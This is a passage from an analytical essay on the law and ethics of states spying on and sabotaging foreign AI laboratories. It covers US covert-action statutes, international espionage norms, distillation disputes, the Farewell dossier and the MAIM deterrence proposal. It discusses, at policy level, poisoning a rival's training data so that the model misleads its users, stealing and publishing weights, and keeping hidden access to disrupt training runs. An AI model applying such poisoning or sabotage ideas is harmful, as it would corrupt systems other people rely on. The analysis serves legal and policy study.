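| Which committees hear of it | Intelligence | Intelligence | Armed services and appropriations |
| When they hear | Normally before it starts | When the agency judges it significant | Every quarter, or within 48 hours after a sensitive operation |

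A military operation is "sensitive" under the U.S. Code if, for example, it carries at least a medium risk of detection, political retaliation or harm to bystanders, and the forces intend it to affect a country or terrorist group they aren't openly fighting.

DeVine writes that an offensive cyber operation may count as covert action only if it has a presidential finding and proceeds under Title 50. That may describe practice accurately, but it reverses the rule, which is that the president is supposed to sign a finding because an operation is covert action. If the finding instead determines whether an operation is covert action, the executive branch can choose how to classify the operation and therefore how much oversight it receives.

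### Eight cases in AI

No court or congressional committee has publicly ruled on any of the cases in the table below. The labels are inferences from the statutes and the 1991 reports, and they apply to an American agency acting secretly against a foreign company's AI project.

| Case | Purpose | Effect | Likely label | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing a data centre | Estimate computing capacity | None on the company | Collection | Hardly any |
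| Recruiting an engineer | Learn test results and plans | The company loses secrets | Collection | The agency may also want him to influence his employer |
| Copying weights to test them | Learn what the model can do | A second copy exists | Collection | Someone may find another use for the copy |
| Copying weights to build on them | Improve the government's own AI | The rival's lead shrinks | Probably no finding needed | A working model may be more than "intelligence" |
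| Passing weights to a domestic company | Strengthen an industry at home | The rival may lose customers | Unsettled | Officials may or may not aim to change conditions abroad |
| Publishing weights anonymously | Destroy the rival's advantage | Anyone can run the model | Covert action | Little, if the government hides its role |
| Keeping dormant access | Read files now and perhaps disrupt later | None until someone uses it | Collection, or traditional military activity | Neither purpose may be primary |
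| Altering training data | Make the model unreliable | The model fails or misleads its users | Covert action, unless the military does it | The 2018 law may cover a military operation |

Recruiting an engineer is one of DeVine's examples of clandestine activity. If the engineer passes on the company's plans and it later loses business as a result, the operation is still collection, because the loss is a by-product. But if his handlers tell him to argue for delaying a release, they are using him to influence the company, and they would probably need a finding even if he kept sending test results.

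Around 1960, CIA officers took a Soviet Lunik spacecraft from a touring exhibition, examined it overnight and put it back. They wanted to learn what the Soviets could build, and a state can learn the same kind of thing about a rival by copying its AI model and testing it.

Weights fit less well into the rules on how agencies handle information they have collected. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) points out that those rules assume separate records that an agency can tag, search and delete, whereas a model stores patterns learned from its training data. If an agency copies a Chinese model that has learned from Americans' private messages, it can't simply find those messages in the weights and remove them. American intelligence agencies received their first interim guidance on applying the rules to AI only in November 2024.

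Building on the weights is harder to classify. Federal law defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or people. A model's weights reveal its maker's capabilities. But a government that uses the model to write its own software wants the capability itself, and may not care what the weights reveal about the company.

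Government lawyers may not need the exception for intelligence, however. Covert action has to aim at conditions abroad, and a better American model changes conditions at home. A stronger America may alter the balance of power, but a new American aircraft carrier does too, and building one isn't considered covert action. This argument would probably succeed. If it did, an agency could take a rival's most valuable model for its government's own use without a finding.

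The case for treating the operation as intelligence collection is weaker when the agency gives the weights to an American company. Presidents have said since 2014 that the United States does not use electronic surveillance to give its companies a competitive advantage, so the transfer might be forbidden whether it counts as collection or covert action. If officials went ahead because they wanted the company to take foreign customers from its rival, they would be trying to change economic conditions abroad while hiding their role. The negotiators of 1991 wanted lawyers to judge each agency's role separately, so the agency that copied the weights for testing might have been collecting intelligence, while the department that passed them on might need a presidential finding.

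Publishing the weights anonymously is a much clearer case of covert action, because the agency already has the model and learns nothing by releasing it. If the agency published them under its own name, the release would be just as damaging and irreversible, but it would not be covert action because the government would have acknowledged its role.

American developers would download the published weights too. The statute forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. The Senate committee accepted that American media might report on operations aimed abroad, so the release would probably be lawful in this respect if the agency's aims were foreign. The release would be harder to defend if officials also hoped it would persuade Congress to loosen rules on AI.

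### Where "primary purpose" stops helping

Suppose an agency has hidden access to the computers on which a foreign company trains its models. It reads internal test results every week for 11 months. The same access would let it ruin a training run, and senior officials have kept it partly for that reason. Congress didn't say how to compare the two uses, so the primary purpose is intelligence if lawyers count reports, but it may be disruption if they ask which use would matter most in a crisis.

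One way to decide is to ask whether the agency would keep the access if it could never use it for disruption. If it would not, disruption is the primary purpose. But this doesn't settle the matter if the agency would keep the access for either collection or disruption alone. The old sole-purpose test would have settled it, because this access plainly has two purposes. However, that test would also have required findings for many ordinary operations with useful side effects, which is partly why nobody applied it.

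The Senate committee allowed agencies to plan a covert action, and to gather intelligence on whether it is feasible, before the president signs a finding. An agency can therefore study a laboratory's computers, work out how to break them and keep its access without a finding. It would be reasonable to apply the statute by requiring a finding as soon as the agency installs anything useful only for disruption, but Congress has not adopted this approach.

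If Cyber Command holds the access, the 2018 law makes primary purpose largely irrelevant, because preparatory actions can be traditional military activities. Congress may still hear little about them, since the 48-hour rule covers operations that the military intends to have an effect, and dormant access has had none. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the rule would not change oversight of cyber operations that prepare for conventional attacks. Congress rewrote the rule's definition in 2021, but the definition still depends on an intended effect, so Ali's concern seems to apply to dormant access today. The quarterly briefings would be the main safeguard.

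An operation's purpose can also change afterward. An agency might copy a model's weights to test them, and an official might propose months later to publish them. The proposal would not turn the earlier copying into covert action, but publication would be a new activity that needed its own presidential finding beforehand. Using the model to improve American software instead might not require a finding at all. The Senate committee's warning against designing operations to avoid the rule is difficult to enforce when each step looks lawful by itself.

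Altering training data raises a different problem, since the agency isn't trying to learn anything. Major Aaron Conti argued in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) that the United States should use its covert action powers to corrupt the data on which adversaries train military AI. He was right to treat this as covert action, at least when an intelligence agency does it. If Cyber Command did it, the operation might count as a traditional military activity, although the command's lawyers would have to explain how corrupting a civilian company's model helped defend the United States. They would also have to consider who else might use the model, since American companies run some of the models that Chinese developers release.

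### Britain and China

Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 does not distinguish between clandestine collection and covert action as American law does. Under the Act, the functions of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) are to obtain information about people outside the British Islands and to perform "other tasks" relating to their actions or intentions. MI6 may do either in the interests of national security or Britain's economic well-being, or to help prevent or detect serious crime.

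On its face, the economic ground could cover spying on a foreign AI company because its products threaten British firms. Parliament later narrowed this ground for many interception and hacking warrants by requiring that the economic interest also be relevant to national security. The wording that defines MI6's general functions remains broader.

British ministers become involved mainly when an operation would otherwise break British law. Under section 7 of the act, a minister can authorise conduct abroad that would otherwise expose officers to criminal or civil liability in Britain. The minister must be satisfied that the conduct is necessary and that its likely consequences are reasonable. A British officer who pays an engineer for secrets may therefore need a minister's authorisation, whereas an American officer would not need a presidential finding to do the same. Senior judges review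 how ministers use these powers, and a committee of Parliament examines some operations, usually after they have ended.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader still. It lists sustainable economic and social development among the interests that intelligence work should protect, and lets intelligence agencies use "necessary" means at home and abroad. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law.

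Western governments often cite that article as a reason to distrust Chinese technology companies. The article would make it hard for a Chinese laboratory to refuse to help study a stolen model, but it does not show that the government has asked any particular laboratory to steal one. The law contains provisions on internal supervision, citizens' complaints and respect for people's rights. It does not distinguish between learning about a foreign company and secretly interfering with it, and it does not require the agencies to notify the legislature of an operation.

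### Whom the American line protects

American law makes the president answerable for secret attempts to change other countries. The Senate committee wanted written findings so that no subordinate could later claim that the president had given permission orally. Advance notice gives a few elected legislators a chance to object while the operation can still be stopped. These rules protect American voters, who could otherwise end up in a conflict that nobody they elected had chosen.

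The foreign company gets no comparable protection. It receives no notice, and a finding may authorise operations that break the law of the company's own country. American statutes also give it little protection. The law against computer hacking exempts authorised intelligence work, and the Economic Espionage Act, under which prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, exempts the American government's activities if they are otherwise lawful.

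The stricter procedure is also not reserved for the operations that would harm the company most. The CIA would need a finding to secretly pay a foreign newspaper to publish an article urging the company to slow down, but probably not to copy the company's best model for the government's own use. The distinction between learning and interfering may still matter morally, but a president can satisfy every requirement for a finding without considering what the operation will do to the company's engineers or customers. Even a significant risk of loss of life appears in the statute only as a reason to tell Congress that an operation has changed.

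## International law and the norm against commercial spying

International law offers little that clearly protects a foreign company left exposed by American law. No general treaty forbids states to spy on one another in peacetime. Nearly every state makes it a crime for foreigners to spy on its territory while sending its own spies abroad. *Should the US engage in espionage for economic gain?* (Carollo, 2015) reports that the American lawyer Stewart Baker told a debate that all espionage violates local law and that every nation practises it.

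The Hague Regulations of 1907, part of the laws of war, allow a state to use spies but also allow its enemy to try and punish those it captures. They define a spy as someone who gathers information in a war zone secretly or under false pretences. Peacetime has no comparable rules, so lawyers have had to argue from more general principles.

### Whether silence means permission

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice upheld the prosecution because France could not point to a rule against it. Many lawyers take the case to mean that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, which would include spying. But spies often do things that international law does prohibit, such as bugging an embassy or secretly crossing a border.

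After the U-2 incident of 1960, a group of lawyers published essays on whether spy flights were legal. *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020) reports that Julius Stone thought states tolerate one another's spying, Quincy Wright called it illegal intervention, and Richard Falk doubted that the question was worth debating.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of experts, sets out how existing international law applies to computer networks. It concludes that peacetime spying does not in itself break international law, though the way a state does it might. The experts considered it a violation of sovereignty for an agent to secretly enter a country and plant spyware from a USB drive, but not for a satellite to observe the country from space.

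Hacking from abroad falls between these cases. Most of the experts thought that copying data remotely broke no rule, however serious the loss, but a few thought it did if the loss was severe enough. The British lawyer Russell Buchan goes further in *Cyber Espionage and International Law* (2018), arguing that breaking into computers on a state's territory violates its sovereignty even if the hacker is abroad. Governments disagree too. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace, whereas the African Union declared in 2024 that any unauthorised access to computer systems in another state's territory is unlawful.

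A test based on territory gives odd results for AI. An American agent who slipped into a Chinese laboratory to read one table of test results would break international law, but a hacker in Maryland who copied the whole model might not. Buchan's position avoids that result, but it would make much of what intelligence services do every day unlawful.

### A liberty with limits

Lubin thinks lawyers should look at why a state spies rather than where. He argues that states have only a weak right to spy. A creditor has a claim to money that the debtor has a duty to pay. But two people who both see a coin in the street are each free to pick it up, and neither has to let the other have it. Lubin thinks spying is a liberty of this second kind, so China may spy on the United States without breaking international law, and the United States may stop the spies, expel them or imprison them.

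He derives the liberty to spy from rights that states already have. A state may defend itself, and it can't do so without knowing what threatens it. International bodies also rely on intelligence from their members when they decide about sanctions or the use of force. States can change these rights and liberties by agreement. The 1972 treaty that protected each superpower's satellites gave both a claim against interference. A promise not to spy would go further and remove the liberty.

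Lubin argues that states have a liberty to spy because it serves national security and international stability, so a state abuses that liberty when it spies for any other purpose. He lists four abuses, which are spying to serve a leader's personal interests, to prepare an unlawful act such as annexing territory, to help companies compete, and to exploit a former colony or similarly vulnerable country.

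His example of the last is Australia's spying on Timor-Leste. In 2004 four Australian officers posed as aid workers renovating government buildings and bugged the prime minister's office during talks over undersea gas. Australia later seized documents from Timor-Leste's lawyer, and Timor-Leste challenged the seizure at the International Court of Justice. The court accepted that a state may have a right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers about a dispute. The two countries settled before any court ruled on the bugging.

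Lubin recognises that an abuse would be hard to prove. The accusing state has to show what the spying was for, and intelligence services hide that. It is also hard to derive a legal liberty from what states do, because custom becomes law when states act in the belief that the law permits or requires it, and governments usually deny their spying rather than defend it as lawful. Lubin leaves open how his theory fits this usual account of custom. The theory does explain fairly well why states protest when they catch spies but keep sending their own.

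### Coercion and trade rules

International law forbids a state from coercing another in matters that each is entitled to decide for itself. In the Strauss Center's *A Conversation on Economic Espionage with Catherine Lotrionte* (2021), Lotrionte, an American lawyer, argues that massive theft can break this rule if it effectively stops a country from competing in world markets.

If Lotrionte is right, victims may respond much more strongly. A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force meant to make the other side stop. If the spying was lawful, the victim may only do things that were lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats. But her argument stretches the idea of coercion, which normally means pressing a state to make a different choice. A theft that the victim hasn't noticed puts no pressure on anyone, and the later loss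 of markets can be severe without being coercive.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires each member to let people and companies protect their trade secrets against dishonest commercial practices. Information qualifies if it is secret, if its secrecy makes it valuable, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of an unreleased model would generally meet these conditions.

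However, TRIPS mainly requires each member to provide protection under its own laws. If Chinese spies steal secrets from a company in San Francisco, the United States, not China, has to give the company a remedy, and it already does. The agreement does not expressly forbid governments to steal secrets abroad. The United States would have a better case if a Chinese company used the stolen method in China and Chinese courts refused to hear the owner's complaint. Even then, China could invoke the agreement's exception for essential security interests, and Lotrionte also sees several obstacles to bringing such a case. TRIPS therefore probably covers a government's failure to protect foreign companies within its own borders, but not its spying as such.

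### Whether common practice can make spying right

If the law leaves so much open, governments may look to what other governments do. The international lawyer Steven Ratner thinks existing practice and law are sources of moral norms. According to Fabre, Ratner holds that norms for states have authority only if states consent to them and can realistically follow them. He also points out that spying often benefits the world by exposing breaches of international law or conduct that is lawful but dangerous. He thinks it is essential to the moral rules between states that democracies and dictatorships are equally free to spy.

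Fabre replies that Ratner's approach makes it difficult to condemn a bad practice that everyone accepts. In 1474 a court convicted the mercenary commander Peter von Hagenbach of crimes that included rapes by his soldiers. But rape remained routine in war, and international law did not explicitly name its use as a weapon a war crime until the late 1990s. Fabre asks how Ratner's approach could have supported someone who called for that rule in 1700. She also imagines that in a hundred years international law might permit states to watch whole populations. Anyone who objected would need a standard that did not come from the practice itself.

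Ratner could answer that accepted practices often conflict, so critics can use one to challenge another. For example, states that watch everybody have usually also signed treaties protecting privacy. This reply works only where a suitable norm already exists, so Fabre's objection still holds for the worst cases. But Ratner's approach has an advantage for rivals, because they can follow a shared rule without agreeing on whose cause is just. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to agree on which country's AI laboratories threaten people's rights. Fabre accepts that practical rules have to allow for such disagreements, but she wants an independent way to judge those rules.

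### The American rule and the pledges of 2015

The ban on stealing secrets to help one's own companies compete is a good test of both views, because it began as one country's policy and went against what many others did. In the 1970s, CIA director Stansfield Turner asked his agency whether it should steal secrets for American companies, and found little support. A later director, Robert Gates, told Congress in 1992 that the agency would not do so, and warned that nearly 20 governments were collecting economic intelligence in ways that harmed American interests.

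President Obama put the ban in writing in *Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2014), after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The directive allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect the security of the United States or its allies, but not to give American companies a competitive advantage. In 2022 President Biden replaced most of the directive with Executive Order 14086, which kept the ban. The ban was still in the order in April 2025, but a president can change an executive order without Congress's approval.

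The order covers signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and similar electronic collection, so its ban does not by itself apply when the CIA recruits an engineer. It also does not stop agencies from giving commercial secrets to officials. An agency that bugged a poor country's ministers before gas talks, as Australia did, could say it was only informing its own negotiators.

In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give companies a competitive advantage. G20 leaders endorsed the same principle two months later. These were political promises rather than treaties, and they had no procedure for settling accusations. They covered only theft through networks, so they did not apply to a spy who photographs documents.

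The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline began in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 the American lawyer Jack Goldsmith had concluded that commercial theft by the Chinese state "never came close to ceasing". Baker (2025), in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*, adds that neither China nor the G20 has renewed its pledge, and he sees no evidence that China's economic espionage has declined. China's army did lose its leading role in this spying to the Ministry of State Security. Baker suspects this was because generals had been selling stolen secrets to companies, though he admits he may be wrong.

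The United States has done little to punish such spying. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the Trump administration paused plans in December 2025 to impose sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because officials feared that sanctions would endanger a trade deal. Salt Typhoon looks more like ordinary espionage than commercial theft, so it may not have broken the 2015 promise. But if the United States won't punish spying on that scale, it will have trouble convincing anyone that it would punish the theft of a training method.

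### The case for dropping the taboo

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thinks the United States should start stealing commercial secrets. He argues that Washington already protects and subsidises industries that compete with China, and that spying for them would be a natural next step. France and Israel face regular accusations of spying for their companies, and he says no other country has renounced the practice. He also says the American rule against it has too many exceptions to give the country much moral standing. The United States may have more secrets to lose than any other country, but the ban becomes less valuable to it as other countries' technology improves and its lead shrinks.

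These arguments show that few states follow the ban, but not that commercial theft is right. If stealing from a firm merely to enrich a competitor wrongs the firm's owners and workers, it still wrongs them when France does it too. The exceptions do not discredit the rule either, because telling a minister about a threat is different from helping a company win customers. Baker is more persuasive when he says the United States has been asking others to accept a rule that suits it particularly well.

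In *Government Spying for Commercial Gain*, a study the CIA published soon after the Cold War, Burton concentrates on the practical difficulties of spying to help companies. Taxpayers would pay for secrets that made a few companies richer. An official would have to choose which companies received them, and the others would probably sue. Giving the secrets to every American company would be expensive and hard to keep quiet. Excluding multinationals would put their American divisions at a disadvantage, but including them could send the secrets back abroad. Burton also worries that commercial spying could lead to war, because a country that loses to its competitors can't go bankrupt as a company can, but it can use its army.

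Baker would treat intelligence like a subsidy when deciding who should benefit. The government would begin with industries that China has targeted for national security reasons. Companies would need security clearances, audited computer security, limits on foreign influence and the ability to use what they learned. He expects the most likely customers to be defence contractors and some makers of technology with both civil and military uses.

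The companies would also have to work closely with the spies, because intelligence officers don't know which secrets matter. Baker recalls hearing that before the Gulf War, a general sat through briefings full of excellent intelligence and then said that all he needed to know was how deep the sand was, which nobody could tell him. But close contact would tempt officers to sell what they collect, as Baker thinks happened in China. According to Carollo, Baker doubted in 2015 that American industry was close enough to its government for this kind of spying to work well.

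Frontier AI makes favouritism worse because only a few American laboratories could use the secrets of DeepSeek or Moonshot, and helping one could change which company leads the field. Several of these laboratories have foreign investors. The leading ones also have trouble protecting their own weights from capable states, so they might fail Baker's security test. If a laboratory lost the stolen secrets to a hacker, the government would have spread the technology further and perhaps exposed whoever supplied the secrets.

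### One file with two uses

The ban assumes that officials can tell a security purpose from a commercial one. Burton considers a borderline case in which the government passes intelligence to a defence contractor to improve a weapon. He concludes that this serves national security rather than commercial gain, because the contractor has already won the contract. This reasoning may be harder to apply to AI, because missiles are sold mainly to governments, while an AI company may sell much the same model to the air force and to banks.

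Suppose an American agency steals a Chinese training method because the Pentagon needs a better model for analysing satellite images. The Pentagon gives the method to the company that builds its models, whose engineers can then use it to train better models of any kind. The company's next commercial product takes customers from the Chinese laboratory. Because nobody intended that result, the operation might satisfy both the American ban and the 2015 understanding, although it has the same commercial effect as theft for commercial gain.

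Lubin's test does not help much with frontier AI. He says technology developed to advance a country's military capabilities is always a legitimate target, and frontier laboratories increasingly do some military work. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to justify spying on an American company with a Pentagon contract, then pass the findings to a Chinese laboratory that works for the army.

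A rule about who may receive stolen secrets would be easier to apply than one about why an agency stole them. It could forbid governments to give the secrets to any company that sells competing products, whatever the reason. This would have a serious drawback, because the best company to build a military system is often the one with the most commercial customers. But without a rule like this, governments can present almost any theft from a frontier laboratory as a matter of security.

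The two purposes also mix when a government protects its companies. After the American advisory on distillation in September, China's Commerce Ministry accused the security agencies of serving private commercial interests, according to The National Law Review. Warning companies about threats is different from stealing for them, and Gates accepted such warnings though he ruled out commercial spying. A warning is harder to justify if it draws on secrets taken from the Chinese companies and includes details of their methods.

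### Whether distillation belongs under the norm

American officials increasingly describe Chinese companies' distillation of American models as theft. WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that is covert, industrial in scale and crosses "the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not cross that line.

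The 2015 understanding covers only theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. That encouragement does not amount to knowingly supporting theft, and neither does the probable awareness that the American agencies alleged.

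Distillation also may not involve stealing a secret, since it imitates a model's behaviour using answers that the developer sells. The Strategist's *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses* notes that this makes traditional infringement claims harder. Under American trade-secret law, studying a product to work out how it was made is not normally improper, but lying to get access to a secret can be. A company is therefore in a worse legal position if it uses thousands of false identities to extract abilities its supplier has restricted than if it breaks one clause of a customer contract.

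OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. If breaking such terms counted as forbidden spying, a company could change the scope of an international norm by editing its terms. It could ban safety tests by foreign governments, then accuse a government of espionage for testing its model through paid access. Ordinary breaches of contract are better left to the companies and the courts. The norm should cover distillation only when a government orders, pays for or knowingly assists an effort to get restricted abilities by deception, and does so to help its companies compete.

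### What recent talks have covered

In July 2026, American officials meeting Chinese regulators in Chengdu warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. That suggests the two governments might agree on a definition, even if neither trusts the other to enforce it.

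None of the commitments reported from Trump and Xi's meetings restricts spying on AI laboratories. At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Before they met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and allow warnings of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He later said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements.

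Some analysts want to go further. The technology analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that the dialogue define red lines, including one on model theft, though Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this too ambitious for the next round. The Strategist calls for governments to apply the G20's promise explicitly to AI. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

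China may have more reason to want such a promise than it did in 2015. Harvey Rishikof, an American national security lawyer, predicted at the debate Carollo describes that countries would take theft more seriously once they had their own innovations to protect. Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models, but they also have unreleased models and methods that American companies would like to see. If the United States adopted Baker's proposal, those laboratories would become targets of spying meant to benefit American companies, and China would have more to gain from a ban that both sides kept.

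## From watching a rival to sabotaging it

Governments that promised not to steal commercial secrets could still watch one another's laboratories. Some strategists want them to do so in order to cripple any project that comes too close to a decisive advance. Governments can hardly call this spying harmless, since they may use what they learn to damage the target.

### Whether the line has moral weight

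American law usually demands more of officials who interfere abroad than of officials who collect secrets, and there are moral reasons to make the same distinction. If a foreign agency only reads a company's test results, the company still has its model, staff and plans, and the agency's government can still change its mind. Ruining a training run destroys months of the company's work and takes away its choice about what to do next. The damage may also reach hospitals and businesses that depend on the same computers, and the company's government may retaliate.

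Governments gather information to use it. A lookout who tells burglars when the owners go out shares the blame if he knows what they plan to do, even though he breaks nothing himself. An analyst who works out which building a rival's AI project can't do without is in much the same position if a minister has already decided to attack the project.

The distinction between collecting intelligence and interfering therefore matters morally, but less than it does in law. Spying for a government that hasn't decided how to respond is only distantly connected to any harm. The more firmly the government has committed itself to attacking if it finds a particular thing, the more the spying counts as the start of the attack, and the government then has to justify both together. But spying can also prevent an attack that would otherwise have gone ahead, if an analyst reports that the project is harmless.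 A government willing to sabotage its rivals therefore has good reason to spy on them first.

### An intruder's purpose

The target can't see what the foreign minister has decided. Steps that one state takes to protect itself can make others feel less safe, and in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applied this old problem in international relations to computer networks. A state that only wants to defend itself has good reason to break into a rival's networks, because it may find out what attacks the rival is preparing. A state that wants to attack also has to break in early, because gaining access takes time. A target that discovers an intruder may be unable to tell whether the state behind it wants to defend itself or to attack.

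In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits turned out to be two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli.

The choice of target sometimes reveals an intruder's purpose. In 2024 American agencies said that a group of Chinese hackers, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, transport and water companies. They judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those services, partly because its targets made little sense for ordinary espionage. Targeting a frontier AI laboratory would not reveal the purpose in this way, because any intelligence service would want to read the laboratory's test results, and a saboteur might want access to the same machines.

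Suppose nine in ten intruders only want to gather information, but missing a saboteur would do the target's country 20 times as much harm as overreacting to a spy. Its government would then do better to treat every intruder as a saboteur. A spying government should weigh the danger of that reaction even if its own purpose is innocent, because it can't expect a rival to take its word for its intentions. It can reduce the danger by using satellites or open sources where they are good enough, and by giving up access it no longer needs for collection.

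### The Farewell dossier

The best-known case of intelligence turning into sabotage began in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, started giving French intelligence thousands of pages about the Soviet programme to steal Western technology. The French code-named him Farewell, and in July President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him. The documents showed which technology Soviet engineers wanted and which officers were collecting it.

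Gus Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff, described what followed in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an article in the CIA's journal. He proposed to CIA director William Casey that the Americans let the Soviets obtain items they were looking for, altered to seem genuine but fail later. According to Weiss, faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

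Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had also served on the council's staff, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that sabotaged software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Weiss's article mentions no explosion. A former KGB officer from the region recalled only a smaller accident that year, which he blamed on poor construction, and no published document confirms Reed's version.

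Vetrov's spying is well documented, and so are some of its results, such as France's expulsion of 47 Soviet officials in 1983. The evidence for the sabotage is thinner, and the explosion may never have happened. That evidence comes largely from Weiss, who was proud of the plan, although the CIA did publish his account.

Defenders of the operation can fairly tell the KGB that the Soviets brought the damage on themselves, since a government that stole nothing would have received nothing faulty. But that argument doesn't justify the risk to workers at a chemical plant, who hadn't stolen anything and could have died if the plans had failed dangerously. The same objection would apply to a deliberately flawed AI model that a government left for a rival to steal, because the rival might use it in hospitals or pass it on to other countries.

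### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The Farewell operation depended on the Soviets not knowing about it, but in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want rivals to expect sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

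They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that the others would have no reason to trust a promise not to. If the state lost control of its AI, the others would be in danger too. They therefore expect rivals to disable a project aimed at sole control before it succeeds, and hope that a state that foresees this will not attempt one.

In nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act beforehand, based on what it believes a laboratory is about to achieve. Stability therefore depends on spying, because the threat does not deter a state that can hide its project. The threat also fails if rivals are just as likely to sabotage harmless projects as real bids for dominance, because a state then gains nothing by holding back. For example, if rivals would sabotage 80 per cent of real bids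 and 10 per cent of harmless projects, restraint lowers a state's risk of sabotage by 70 percentage points, but if they would sabotage half of each, restraint makes no difference.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They would like inspections to supplement the spying.

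*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Laboratories would then have to stay somewhat exposed, and the weaknesses that let in a foreign government's observers may also let in thieves who want the model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on rival AI projects or prepare to disrupt them, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. If so, a laboratory that finds an intruder is right to fear sabotage as well as spying.

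### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that threatening sabotage would make a state stop its project. Stopping means losing the project for certain, while sabotage might fail, so the state may as well carry on unless being sabotaged would leave it worse off than stopping.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can still be useful against a rival that won't stop. If other states attach their threats to especially dangerous methods, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also divert money from research to defences. If it refuses every request for transparency, the other states learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable answer, but it defends a more modest policy of slowing and steering a race instead of preventing it.

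Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one threatening everyone else. Their argument has some force against a government that really is seeking dominance, but less against a company that wants to sell software and whose government has no such plan, since the company's staff may have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack. The argument also applies to the United States, since a Chinese official could quote the *AI Action Plan*'s call for dominance to justify sabotaging OpenAI.

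Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Laboratories are likely to approach that point gradually, as AI does more of the work of building its successors. A spy would have to judge how much people still contribute, which even the laboratory's own managers may disagree about. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such limits can be imprecise, and point out that nobody has brought down the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly which cyberattack would lead to war. But an attack on a power grid is obvious once it happens, whereas a recursion might look like the laboratory's normal work.

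### What spies could get wrong

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss an advance that comes from better algorithms, as DeepSeek's partly did. A breakthrough may also come faster than an agency can confirm it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, American officials might mistake this for a sprint towards superintelligence.

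A state that fears sabotage will want to seem less advanced than it is, so it may spread false information as well as keep secrets. Its rival will know this and trust reassuring reports less. Arnold fears that each government might then attack early because it expects the other to. He adds that spies who get close enough to judge a rival's progress are also close enough to steal its methods, so spying may speed up the race.

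Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they say the race causes this problem whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They also say rivals would have time to respond to a recursion, because most projections put months or years between its start and superintelligence, rather than the days or weeks that critics fear.

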